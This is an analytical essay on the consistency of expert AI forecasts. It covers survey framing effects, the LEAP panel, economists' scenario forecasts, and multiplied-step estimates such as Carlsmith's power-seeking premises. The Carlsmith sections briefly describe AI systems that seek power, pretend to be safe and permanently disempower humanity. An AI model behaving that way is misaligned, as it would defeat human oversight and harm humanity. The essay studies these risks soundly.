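Most expert forecasts of AI milestones come from surveys. Only a few near-term forecasts have come due so far, so the surveys are better evidence of whether experts' forecasts are consistent than of whether they are accurate. Researchers have asked different experts nearly the same question in different forms, and have asked the same experts for both a direct estimate and estimates of its parts.

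### All tasks or all occupations

In October 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, who report the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, asked in two ways when AI would be able to do everything that people do. They received 1,714 forecasts of when unaided machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and 774 of when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply. Both questions were about feasibility, not adoption.

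An occupation is more or less a set of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. The forecast date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, but in all three editions of the survey it was more than sixty years later.

| Survey | Even chance of all tasks | Even chance of all occupations | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
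| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |

Between 2016 and 2023, a period that included the release of ChatGPT, the forecast date for all tasks moved by only 14 years. Choosing between two similar words in the question changed the forecast by about five times as much.

The gap is also large in probability terms. The 2023 respondents gave full automation of occupations a 10% chance by 2037 and a 50% chance by 2116. An exponential curve fitted to both points gives about 16% by 2047, the year by which respondents gave a 50% chance on the other question. If the two questions describe the same event, at least one of these probabilities is wrong by 17 points or more.

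Grace and colleagues say they don't know what causes the gap. They suggest that it may be purely a framing effect, or that respondents may see tasks and occupations as less closely connected than the definitions imply. An earlier draft of the paper suggested that respondents might associate occupations more with physical work, or might forecast when employers would adopt the machines even though they were told to ignore adoption.

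Different instructions may also explain part of the gap, but not all of it. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major negative disruption, so its answers are conditional probabilities. For this difference alone to account for probabilities of 50% and 16% by 2047, respondents would have to put the chance of a disruption that rules out the milestone at about two thirds.

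The order of the questions is the explanation that matters most for decomposition. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents forecast when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then named an existing job they expected to be among the last to be automated, and gave a date for it. These questions are close to a chain, because full automation requires automating every job on the list. Kruger and Evans found that people give longer estimates for a task after listing its parts, and the same may have happened here.

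If so, the later date isn't necessarily the more careful one. Naming the last job helps people consider the real bottleneck, which they may overlook when estimating the date directly. But it also encourages them to judge that job by today's rate of progress. By the time machines can do the work of surgeons and AI researchers, they will probably be improving much faster at everything else, and a forecaster who doesn't account for this will give too late a date. The published results aren't enough to distinguish between the explanations, because the two questions differ in several ways. Asking some respondents about all occupations without first showing them the list of jobs would show how much the list matters.

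### Dates or probabilities

AI Impacts also varied the form of the question. Half of the respondents gave the probability of each milestone by fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. The other half gave the number of years until each milestone would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having happened. The first group's answers implied a 50% chance of AI being able to do all tasks within 34 years, and the second group's implied the same chance within 17 years.

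If the first group's probabilities follow an exponential curve, as the survey's combined forecast for all tasks roughly does, they imply a chance of about 29% within 17 years, compared with 50% in the second group. Neither group broke its forecast into parts. This complicates comparisons between decomposed forecasts and direct estimates, because asking for a date instead of a probability can move the direct estimate by about 20 points. Grace and colleagues fit a curve to each person's three answers and average all the curves, so their headline dates combine both forms of the question.

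They also calculated a third date by decomposition. Respondents estimated how far their own area of AI had moved towards human-level performance since they began working in it. Someone who thinks that the area covered a third of the distance in 10 years would expect the rest to take another 20 at the same speed. The median projection was 19 years, close to the 24 years from asking directly about all tasks and far from the 93 for all occupations. The method ignores acceleration, which makes its projections too late, since 60% of respondents said that progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the field. It also covers only one area per person, which makes its projections too early, since the milestone requires even the slowest area to reach human level.

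### What the expert panel's percentages measure

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, began in June 2025. Every month, the Forecasting Research Institute asks the panel's AI scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers for forecasts. It also surveys members of the public and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts).

The first wave presented three scenarios for AI at the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate one, it can do almost all such jobs that take five days. In the rapid one, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. On average, experts answered 28% for slow progress and 23% for rapid progress, leaving 49% for moderate. The institute published these figures as probabilities.

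Bouchard (2025) objected in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* that even the slow scenario assumes a lot of progress, including household robots that can make coffee and unload a dishwasher. Respondents had no option for a world in which AI barely improves. Bouchard argued that this could anchor them, making rapid progress look like one end of a reasonable range. The concern fits the evidence on partition dependence.

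Connacher Murphy, who co-wrote the panel's report, replied that respondents were choosing the *best match*, so the slow scenario also covers anything slower. More scenarios would have made a long survey longer, and other questions covered a wider range of outcomes. Some panelists even thought AI had already reached the slow scenario. Bouchard answered, correctly, that nobody can measure the bias from one version of a question, and that the institute would need to test at least two. Murphy said such tests were under way.

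Progress since then has weakened the complaint for software but not for robots, and the scenarios combine the two. By May 2026, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model could complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a human expert about three hours, according to a benchmark that the Forecasting Research Institute asks its panel to forecast.

A second objection, more technical and harder to answer, was that the question asked what percentage of LEAP's panelists would choose each scenario at the end of 2030, rather than how probable each scenario was. Bouchard pointed out that someone who is 51% sure that 30% of panelists will choose the slow scenario and someone who is 99% sure of it should both answer 30%. A pseudonymous forum writer, titotal, worked out the consequences in detail.

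Take an expert who gives rapid progress a probability of 0.2. If progress is rapid, the expert expects 85% of panelists to say so. If it isn't, 10% will choose the rapid scenario anyway. These beliefs lead to three different answers:

| What the question asks for | Answer |
|---|---|
| Probability that progress is rapid | 20% |
| Best guess at the share of panelists who choose "rapid", scored by squared error | 25% |
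| Best guess at the same share, scored by absolute error | 10% |

The second answer is a scenario mixture (0.2 × 0.85 + 0.8 × 0.10), which respondents would have had to work out in their heads after reading several pages of scenario descriptions. Many probably just gave their probability instead. Because nobody knows which respondents did this, the published averages can't be converted into probabilities.

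The Forecasting Research Institute chose its wording because people may disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, but anyone can count panelists' answers. It nevertheless accepted the criticism, and by early December 2025 it had changed the report to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. In its later survey of economists, it asked for the probability that each scenario would be the one a panel of experts chose most often. That is a real probability, and in the example above it equals the expert's own 20%. It would differ if the expert thought the panel might get the answer wrong.

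### Two-step forecasts of AGI

By 2026, LEAP was also using chains. In April and May, its median answers were an 80% chance of AGI before 2100 and, if AGI arrives by then, a 50% chance by 2050. Multiplying these gives a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute also published the quartiles of the conditional forecast, 25% by 2039 and 75% by 2065, which the same calculation turns into overall chances of 20% and 60%. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100, but their median date if it does arrive was 2047, so their chain reaches 40% three years earlier.

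These products are only approximate, because each median may come from a different person. Suppose that a panel has three experts:

| Expert | AGI before 2100 | By 2050, if before 2100 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.475 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.24 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.27 |
| Median | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.27 |

Multiplying the medians gives 0.40, but the median of the experts' own forecasts is 0.27. Multiplying medians is exact when ranking the experts by their confidence in AGI puts them in the same order as ranking them by how soon they expect it. It fails when some experts, like expert C, doubt that AGI will arrive this century but think it will come soon if it does. Multiplying each expert's answers first and then taking the median of the products avoids this error.

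The institute did something like this in its next wave to estimate how much of the risk of a global catastrophe experts attribute to AI. It divided each respondent's probability of a catastrophe caused by AI by their probability of one from any cause, then took the median, which was 67% for a world with rapid AI progress. Dividing the two published medians, 10% and 15%, happens to give the same answer.

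Even as an approximation, the AGI chain is hard to reconcile with another LEAP forecast. In February 2026, the median expert gave a 20% chance to the rapid scenario by 2030. The later answers imply the same 20% chance of AGI by 2039. If rapid progress meant AGI, these forecasts would imply almost no chance that AGI would first arrive between 2031 and 2039. The forecasts are compatible if the rapid scenario is often the best match without meeting the panel's strict definition of AGI. The experts may have had this in mind, or they may have answered the two questions without comparing them.

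### Catastrophe in a slow world and a rapid one

LEAP's May and June 2026 wave collected forecasts conditional on the scenarios. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the median expert's probability that AI will directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years.

| AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
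|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The institute describes this as a roughly fivefold increase in risk, which is right for 2050 and 2100, but the increase for 2030 is more than twelvefold.

To get an overall probability from these figures, a forecaster has to weight each one by the chance of its scenario. The published summary omits the forecast for the moderate scenario, which experts consider most likely. If that forecast lies between the other two, weighting by the average scenario probabilities from the institute's survey of economists (39% slow, 47% moderate, 14% rapid) gives an overall probability between about 3% and 7% by 2100. The range is wide because the missing forecast has nearly half of the weight.

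The difference between the rows also reflects more than the effects of rapid progress, because worlds with rapid progress probably differ in other ways, such as having more investment or weaker regulation. Experts seem to have taken this into account in their cybercrime forecasts in the same wave. Their median forecast for losses reported to the FBI in 2026 was $25 billion if AI progress through 2030 is slow and $31 billion if it is rapid. The speed of progress in 2029 can't affect crime in 2026, so the experts apparently reasoned that if progress turns out to be rapid by 2030, it is already faster now. In a chain of conditional forecasts, the probabilities of later steps need the same kind of update based on the earlier steps.

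The catastrophe forecasts are more trustworthy when compared with each other than as absolute probabilities, because people struggle to express very low probabilities. Bouchard cites an experiment from the institute's 2023 research on existential risk. When respondents gave the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median was 5%. When they gave it as "1 in X", with examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million, about 750,000 times lower. Murphy replied that this is a problem of measuring low probabilities, separate from the wording effects at issue in the dispute over scenarios.

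The distinction is fair, but the measurement problem is serious for any list of unlikely alternatives. A forecaster who thinks in whole percentages can't go below 1% without calling an event impossible. Ten separate routes to catastrophe at 1% each add up to 10%, even if the forecaster considers each one close to negligible. Asking for odds and giving familiar rare events for comparison makes it easier to give smaller numbers. The experiment doesn't show that these smaller numbers are more accurate, because the examples may have pushed estimates too low, just as the percentage scale may have kept them too high.

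The next wave asked about benefits. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* includes a forecast that life expectancy would jump by ten years in a world of rapid progress. The chances of both the best and the worst outcomes therefore depend on how likely rapid progress is, and experts disagree widely about that. In February, the middle half of their estimates ranged from 10% to 30%.

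### Economists' direct and conditional forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute's survey of 69 economists allows the closest comparison between experts' direct and decomposed forecasts. Each economist gave a probability for each scenario, a forecast of growth and other outcomes in each scenario, and an overall forecast of the same outcomes. The institute published the median answers. The last column below weights the three conditional forecasts by the economists' average scenario probabilities. All figures are percentages for 2030, and the growth rates are annual averages over the preceding five years.

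| Outcome | Direct | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | Recombined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth | 2.5 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 3.3 | 2.5 |
| Growth in labour productivity | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| Unemployment rate | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 6.0 | 5.1 |
| AI's share of US electricity use | 4.0 | 2.3 | 4.9 | 7.4 | 4.2 |
| Work hours assisted by generative AI | 10.1 | 8.0 | 12.9 | 24.2 | 12.6 |

For GDP growth, the two methods agree. For productivity and AI use at work, the recombined forecast is about a fifth to a quarter higher than the direct one, so the economists expected more from AI when they considered it scenario by scenario. Part of that gap may be an artefact of using medians, because a weighted average of medians tends to exceed the overall median when an outcome could turn out far above expectations but not far below. The 2050 forecasts for AI use, however, agree closely, at 40.0 for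 the direct estimate and 39.5 for the recombined one.

In February 2026, LEAP's own economists answered a shorter version of the survey. Their median probability was 20% for the rapid scenario, compared with 10% in the main survey, and 25% for the slow scenario, compared with 40%. Their direct forecast of GDP growth was still 2.5%. Recombining each group's median answers gives about 2.4% for the main survey and 2.7% for LEAP's economists. The comparison is loose because the two groups were different economists, but it suggests that direct forecasts of growth rest more on the historical average, which the survey displayed on screen, than on beliefs about AI.

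### How the institute checked for coherence

The researchers checked every participant's answers for inconsistencies and invited the experts to revise them, with an extra $50 for those who spent substantial time on it. They didn't contact the members of the public.

One check compared each participant's direct forecast with the forecast implied by their scenarios, calculated as in the table above. As published, it flagged a participant only when the two differed by more than five times the direct forecast, so in practice it caught little except typing errors. An economist who directly forecast 2.5% growth would have been flagged only if their scenarios implied growth above 15% or below −10%. For labour force participation, the share of adults who work or look for work, the economists forecast 61%, so no implied rate from 0% to 100% could have been flagged.

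Another check flagged any direct forecast outside the range of the three conditional ones, since a weighted average of the three must fall within that range. Only this check led the researchers to remove answers that participants left unchanged. After removals, the main chart of GDP growth included 64 of the 69 economists but only 261 of the 401 members of the public. The public's figure shows that many people break even this loose rule when nobody prompts them to look again.

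The researchers also checked whether forecasts rose or fell steadily from slow to rapid progress, whether they moved in the opposite direction from what most participants expected, and whether the values were plausible. They acknowledged that a reasonable person could fail some of these checks.

Removing the incoherent answers barely changed the results. The economists' direct forecast of growth stayed at 2.5%, and their forecast for the rapid scenario fell from 3.5% to 3.3%. Any improvement in the accuracy of the medians must therefore be small.

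### Where the economists' uncertainty comes from

The survey also helps show which part of a scenario mixture deserves the most work. The researchers split the uncertainty in the economists' combined forecasts into the part that would remain if everyone knew which scenario was coming and the part that would disappear. For GDP growth in 2030, the split was as follows.

| Source of the variance | Share |
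|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% |
| Disagreement between economists about growth within the same scenario | 16.1% |
| Differences between scenarios | 5.2% |

Disagreement about the likelihood of rapid progress accounts for only 0.3 points of the last row. The researchers concluded, contrary to a 2025 analysis by Cunningham, that economists disagree much more about AI's effect on the economy than about how fast AI will improve. The method can produce the opposite answer. In an invented example, two forecasters expect growth of 8% and 6% if progress is rapid, and 2% and 2.4% otherwise. Differences between scenarios then account for 89% of the variance.

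This analysis depends on an assumption that makes it useless as a test of coherence. The economists gave full ranges for growth overall and under rapid progress, but only a single number for each of the other two scenarios. The researchers therefore merged slow and moderate progress and derived the missing distribution by assuming that each economist was consistent. Write p for the probability of rapid progress, μ for an average and σ² for a variance, with the subscripts U for the overall forecast, R for rapid progress and S for slow or moderate progress. Then

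μ_S = (μ_U − pμ_R) / (1 − p)

σ_S² = [σ_U² − pσ_R² − p(1 − p)(μ_R − μ_S)²] / (1 − p)

With the economists' typical answers (2.5% growth overall, 3.3% under rapid progress, and a 0.14 probability of rapid progress), the first formula gives average growth of 2.4% without rapid progress. The economists' own forecasts for slow and moderate progress average 2.3%, so the assumption causes little error in this case.

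The second formula doesn't work for some answers. Suppose that an economist's overall forecast has a standard deviation of 0.8 points, but the economist gives rapid progress a probability of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 2 points. Rapid progress alone would contribute 0.2 × 2² = 0.8 to the overall variance, which is only 0.8² = 0.64. The remaining scenarios would need a negative variance, so no consistent set of beliefs fits these answers. Between 11% and 21% of the economists' distributions failed in this way, depending on the question and year, and the researchers left them out. Some of these failures may come from the curves that the researchers fitted to the answers.

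Merging the slow and moderate scenarios also hides some of the difference between them, since the economists expected growth of 2.0% in the first and 2.6% in the second. If we treat the medians as averages, a three-way split would raise the share due to differences between scenarios from about 5% to about 8%. Either way, these scenarios separate the possible growth rates poorly, and knowing that progress won't be rapid would reduce the standard deviation of the growth forecast by only 9%. Andradóttir and Bier's analysis suggests that scenarios help most when outcomes differ a lot between them and little within them. An AI milestone should depend much more directly on the speed of progress, so the same three scenarios could be far more useful for forecasting one.

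Ambiguity in the scenarios may explain some of the disagreement within them. Each scenario combines progress in research, software, creative work and robotics, and two economists may imagine different mixtures of these under "rapid progress". In their written explanations, those who departed from the descriptions usually assumed faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics. The researchers took this common pattern as a sign that the ambiguity had only a small effect. But an economist who assumes advanced software and poor robots is forecasting a different economy from one who assumes both work well, and the survey records both forecasts under the same scenario.

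## Published estimates that multiply steps

A few writers have split a forecast into steps themselves and published a probability and a reason for each step, so readers can see which judgments produce the final figure. Multiplying the steps gives a 5% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2070 in one of these forecasts, and a 0.4% chance that AI will be able to do nearly all human work by 2043 in another. Critics argue that the method itself makes estimates like these too low.

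### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, estimated the chance that AI systems will permanently take power from humanity by 2070. His argument concerns what he calls APS systems (for advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness). These systems make plans, understand how gaining power would serve those plans, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or military strategy. Each probability below assumes that all the earlier premises are true.

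| Premise, by 2070 | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
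| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith gave 40% to the premise about difficulty because he expected testing to reveal many problems before deployment, and because a system that successfully pretends to be safe would need a fairly specific set of incentives. He gave 65% to serious damage, meaning at least a trillion dollars, because the earlier premises already grant that dangerous systems are tempting to use. He gave 40% to that damage growing into a complete loss of human power, because a trillion dollars is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina.

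He was unsure of the result, which ran from about 1% to about 40% with low and high guesses for the premises. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about. In May 2022, he raised the total to more than 10% without giving new numbers for the premises. An increase of that size doesn't require a large change to any one probability. Raising each of the first five by a seventh, to 74%, 91%, 46%, 74% and 46%, doubles the product to 10%.

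To check whether the number of steps affected the answer, Carlsmith wrote a version with three premises: APS systems become feasible (65%), safe ones are much harder to build than attractive unsafe ones (35%), and unsafe ones cause an existential catastrophe (20%). The product is 4.6%. Two more versions are about things going well instead of badly, but each probability is exactly 100% minus the original, so the answer had to be the same.

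Carlsmith's three-premise estimate was 4.6%, below his original six-premise estimate of 5.1%. It should have been at least as high, because every future that satisfies all six premises also satisfies the three. The gap is small enough to come from rounding the premise probabilities to the nearest five percentage points. Carlsmith doubted that the exercise did much to remove bias, since he had got used to thinking in six steps and had tried to keep the versions consistent.

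### Reviewers and superforecasters

Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker where Carlsmith worked, asked others to review the draft, and he collected their probabilities in *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. The twelve reviewers' overall probabilities ranged from 0.00002% (the philosopher David Thorstad) to more than 77% (Nate Soares), with a median just under 3%. Thorstad gave 0.1% to the premise about difficulty and 0.5% to the one about complete loss of power. Soares merged the six premises into three and gave each at least 85%.

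Most reviewers' overall estimates match the product of their probabilities for each step. One exception is the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, whose step probabilities multiply to 44% but whose overall estimate was 65%. He and Soares both worried that the report's structure pushed estimates down.

Superforecasters later answered the same questions. In *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2023), Carlsmith reports their median answers after they had worked alone, debated as a team and made a final update.

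| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| APS systems feasible | 65% | 80% |
| Strong incentives | 80% | 90% |
| Safe systems much harder to build | 40% | 58% |
| Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| Permanent loss of power | 40% | 5% |
| Existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| Product | 5.1% | 0.2% |
| Overall forecast | 5% | 1% |

The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the first three premises and far more optimistic about the rest, a difference that an overall total would not show. But their steps don't match their overall forecast, which is five times the product of the steps (last row). Some of that gap may come from multiplying medians, as with the expert panel's AGI forecasts. The survey also included a question about whether, and in which direction, the product of a respondent's steps differed from the probability they would have given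 directly. This is a good question for anyone who forecasts by multiplying steps.

Carlsmith did not move far towards the superforecasters' estimates. He noted that the final premise is largely a question of ethics, so their record of predicting events gives little reason to defer to them on it.

### Ten steps to transformative AGI

Open Philanthropy later ran an essay contest on AI, whose judges put the chance of AGI by 2043 at between 10% and 45%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) argued in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* that these estimates were much too high. Ari Allyn-Feuer ran AI products at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders was a research engineer at OpenAI. The contest defined AGI roughly as AI that can quickly and cheaply learn nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders called this "transformative AGI" and took it to require large-scale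 deployment.

| Step | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| We invent the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| AIs can learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% | 3.8% |
| We invent cheap, good robots and make them at scale | 60% | 2.3% |
| We massively expand production of chips and power | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% | 0.74% |
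| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% | 0.67% |
| Wars don't derail progress | 70% | 0.47% |
| Pandemics don't | 90% | 0.42% |
| Severe depressions don't | 95% | 0.40% |

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders calculated the 16% separately, starting from an estimate that the human brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second. They gave an 80% chance that AGI will need an amount within a factor of 10,000 of that. They judged existing hardware to be about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than the brain and expected it to improve by no more than about 100 times in 15 years. Hardware would then still be about 1,000 times less cost-efficient than the brain, so AGI would be cheap enough only if it needed far less computation than their estimate for the brain.

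Allyn-Feuer and Sanders argue for other steps more briefly. They gave fast learning only a 40% chance because many human skills take years of practice in which each attempt depends on the last. They assumed a 10% chance of a severe depression within twenty years and a 50% chance that one would delay AGI past 2043, which gives the 5% risk in the last row.

In "Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely", Allyn-Feuer and Sanders conceded that a product of ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds". They thought the step probabilities needed to reach 10%, a geometric mean of about 79%, looked unreasonably high, and that even 3% was unlikely.

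### The multiple-stage fallacy

Yudkowsky named the multiple-stage fallacy in 2016, using a political forecast as the example. In August 2015, the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver had listed six stages Trump would have to pass and given each a probability of 50%, which multiplies to 1.6%. By the time Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had passed four of the six, and prediction markets put his chance of winning the nomination at 74%. Silver's 50% for each of the two remaining stages implied 25%.

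Yudkowsky made three charges against this way of reasoning:

- Forecasters don't update enough on the earlier steps. They may know that each later probability should assume the earlier successes, but imagining a surprise changes their minds less than living through it.
- They overlook other routes, and so treat steps as necessary when the outcome could come about without them. Yudkowsky didn't think this mattered much in Silver's case.
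- They avoid high probabilities, so almost any event looks unlikely once someone has split it into enough steps. A motivated sceptic will be tempted to add more.

If an event with a true probability of 0.9 is split into 24 equally likely steps that must all happen, each step needs a probability of 0.996. A forecaster who gives each step 0.95, which sounds confident, will estimate the event's probability at 0.29.

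The Trump example is good evidence that Silver updated too little at the end of the chain, because his 25% and the market's 74% are forecasts of the same two stages. It is weaker evidence about the whole forecast, because replacing 25% with 74% raises the original estimate only from 1.6% to 4.6%. Silver's probabilities for the first four stages may also have been too low, or Trump may simply have won despite being unlikely to. Yudkowsky also chose the case after seeing how it was turning out, and admitted that it was too late to register a disagreement in advance.

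Yudkowsky also criticized Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) will work. Kaufman had multiplied the chances of avoiding a long list of failures. He replied that his probabilities were conditional and that he had looked for other routes to success and found them much less likely. He also wanted to see more examples of people using the method before anyone called it a fallacy.

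A commenter defended part of Yudkowsky's criticism with an example. Kaufman's estimates gave freezing and storage only about a 3% chance of going well. If they did go well, the most likely explanation might be that cryonics had become popular and well funded, which would also make it more likely that someone would develop the technology for revival. Estimating each of some 30 steps given that the earlier ones succeeded is hard, even for someone who knows it is necessary.

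### Do the two chains update enough?

Carlsmith listed this problem himself and tried to deal with it. For instance, he wrote that his probability of serious damage goes up a lot once he assumes the earlier premises. It is hard for a forecaster to tell whether his own adjustment is large enough, but the reviewers' answers give some idea of how much the probability of a later step might have to change.

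One forum writer calculated the correlation between each pair of premises across the reviewers. Of the 15 correlations, 13 were positive, so reviewers who found one premise likely tended to find the others likely too. If each correlation were equally likely to be positive or negative, at least 13 would be positive only 0.4% of the time. The writer told readers to put almost no trust in this calculation. The correlations share the same data, so they aren't independent. The 0.4% is the chance of getting such a result by luck alone, which is different from the chance that luck produced the result. The writer also wasn't sure they would have included the result if it had pointed the other way.

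Some agreement is also built in, because Soares had merged several premises and the writer filled the gaps by dividing Soares's high probabilities evenly between them.

The reviewers' probabilities are more useful for a different calculation. A forecaster who can't decide between the nine reviewers who gave all six probabilities might treat their views as equally likely to be right. The plain average of the nine answers is then right for the first premise. For each later premise, the forecaster should give more weight to reviewers who thought the earlier premises likely, because those premises holding would be evidence for their views. The earlier example of two pictures of AI progress uses the same method with invented opinions.

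| Premise | Plain average of nine reviewers | Average after updating on earlier premises |
|---|---|---|
| APS systems feasible | 62% | 62% |
| Strong incentives | 67% | 64% |
| Safe systems much harder to build | 52% | 62% |
| Over $1 trillion of damage | 58% | 66% |
| Permanent loss of power | 53% | 74% |
| Existential catastrophe | 84% | 94% |
| Product | 5.6% | 11.2% |

Failing to update later premises on earlier ones halves the final probability. The fifth premise has to move by 21 points, which is more than most people would think to adjust a probability for something they had only supposed. Kokotajlo's estimates account for over 40% of the final figure, but the result doesn't depend on one pessimist, since the products without Kokotajlo are 4.0% and 7.1%. The nine people were not a random sample, so the 11.2% is not an estimate of the risk. It shows only how large the effect of failing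 to update can be when informed people disagree this much.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also claimed to have conditioned each step properly on the earlier ones, and in places they clearly did. They assumed that a world on its way to transformative AGI would build chip factories and power plants much faster than today's. They also made some obstacles worse, reasoning that governments are more likely to regulate a technology that threatens everyone's job, and that a rival power is more likely to start a war if it fears being left behind. Yudkowsky's account leaves out the possibility that success at an early step can lower the odds of a later one.

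The order of Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's steps creates a different problem. In the listed order, their 70% for war is the chance that no war stops transformative AGI, given that the algorithms, cheap computing, robots and factories have already arrived in time. By then, a war would have little left to stop. They allow in a footnote that some steps might make more sense in another order, and they could legitimately judge wars first and then the factories, assuming no war. But then the chance of war shouldn't include the extra danger that AGI brings, which they did include. The order can't account for most of their pessimism, though, because the product is still only 1.1% without any of the five ways to derail progress.

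The software steps overlap more seriously. When a critic asked online what the 60% for algorithms meant, Sanders answered that it was the chance of having algorithms that can learn nearly any human task with realistic amounts of time and computing power. If that step already includes realistic time and computing power, then once it succeeds, fast learning and low cost should be much more likely than 40% and 16%. Doubling both probabilities would raise the final estimate from 0.4% to 1.6%.

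### Does reluctance to give high numbers matter?

The objection that forecasters avoid high probabilities is weaker for these two estimates because both also include steps with low probabilities. If a forecaster pulls every probability towards 50%, the high steps come out too low and the low steps too high, so the errors partly cancel when the steps are multiplied.

If these estimates shrink every log odds to 63% of its true size, as the timid forecaster described earlier does, correcting them raises Carlsmith's 65% to 73%, his 80% to 90% and his 95% to 99%, but lowers his two 40% steps to 34%. The product rises only from 5.1% to 5.6%. For Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, the correction lowers the product from 0.40% to 0.25%, mostly because the 16% for running costs becomes 7%.

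Perhaps people are reluctant to give high probabilities but not low ones. Correcting only the steps above 50% gives 7.6% for Carlsmith and 0.7% for Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, which would be unlikely to change most people's views much.

The number of steps matters more here than the average probability per step. The geometric mean of the step probabilities is 61% for Carlsmith and 58% for Allyn-Feuer and Sanders. Six steps at 58% would give about 4%, so most of the difference between the two final figures comes from having ten steps instead of six. Using ten steps is not an error if all ten are necessary and distinct, but finding each probability reasonable does not establish that they are.

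### Routes around a step

Carlsmith agreed that his product is a lower bound. Someone might build dangerous systems out of scientific curiosity, without strong incentives, or accidentally deploy a system that nobody found attractive. Systems that don't meet his definition might also seek power. He added a percentage point or two for such cases, an adjustment he called unprincipled. In an online discussion, he pointed out that almost any catastrophe of this kind requires the last three premises to hold, so the only premises likely to be bypassed are those about incentives and the difficulty of building safe systems. He doubted that cases bypassing them made up more than half of the risk. If they made up exactly half, the total would be 10%.

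Allyn-Feuer and Sanders answered the same charge by saying that their steps were generic and assumed no particular algorithms. Their one strong assumption, which they defended at length, was that transformative AGI by 2043 would almost certainly run on ordinary silicon chips from very expensive factories. The step about robots is also hard to skip, because their definition requires AI to do nearly all valuable work, and AI without bodies can't do that.

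The requirement that AI learn faster than humans is easier to avoid. People learn most physical skills within ten years, so an AI invented by 2030 could learn at human speed and still meet the deadline. The critic who asked about the 60% also pointed out that thousands of copies can practise at once and that research-only AI could speed up everything else. Sanders replied that AGI may arrive too late for slow learning, and that practice in the real world is much harder to speed up than practice in a simulated game. The step is therefore necessary only in futures where AGI comes late, but the estimate multiplies by its probability in all of them.

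Such omissions matter more when the product is small. If there were a 2% chance of reaching transformative AGI when at least one of the ten steps fails, the total would be 2.4%, six times the published 0.4%. The same 2% would raise Carlsmith's estimate only from 5.1% to 7%.

### Is a direct estimate any safer?

The chain rule still gives the right answer for any number of steps if the forecaster supplies the right conditional probabilities. Several commenters on Yudkowsky's post complained that the name "multiple stage fallacy" invites people to dismiss any chain without finding the mistake in it. Another quoted a participant in the Good Judgment Project, who recalled that its top forecasters routinely multiplied stages and that nobody thought this was inaccurate. This recollection doesn't measure accuracy, and most of the project's questions closed within months.

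Carlsmith replied that reducing an argument to very few premises, or forecasting the conclusion directly, can hide how many things have to go right. He added that a bias in one method doesn't show that another is better, and that some outcomes require many conditions. The Basel experiment with marbles supports him here, since multiplying separate estimates was usually more accurate than judging the pair as a whole.

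When people have estimated the same AI risk both directly and by multiplying steps, the direct estimate has tended to be higher. The superforecasters gave 1% directly and 0.2% by multiplying, and Kokotajlo gave 65% and 44%. Yudkowsky's argument and the research on stories both predict this gap, but if the research on stories explains it, the error is in the direct estimate. Nobody can score either estimate before 2070.

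### Carrying uncertainty through the chain

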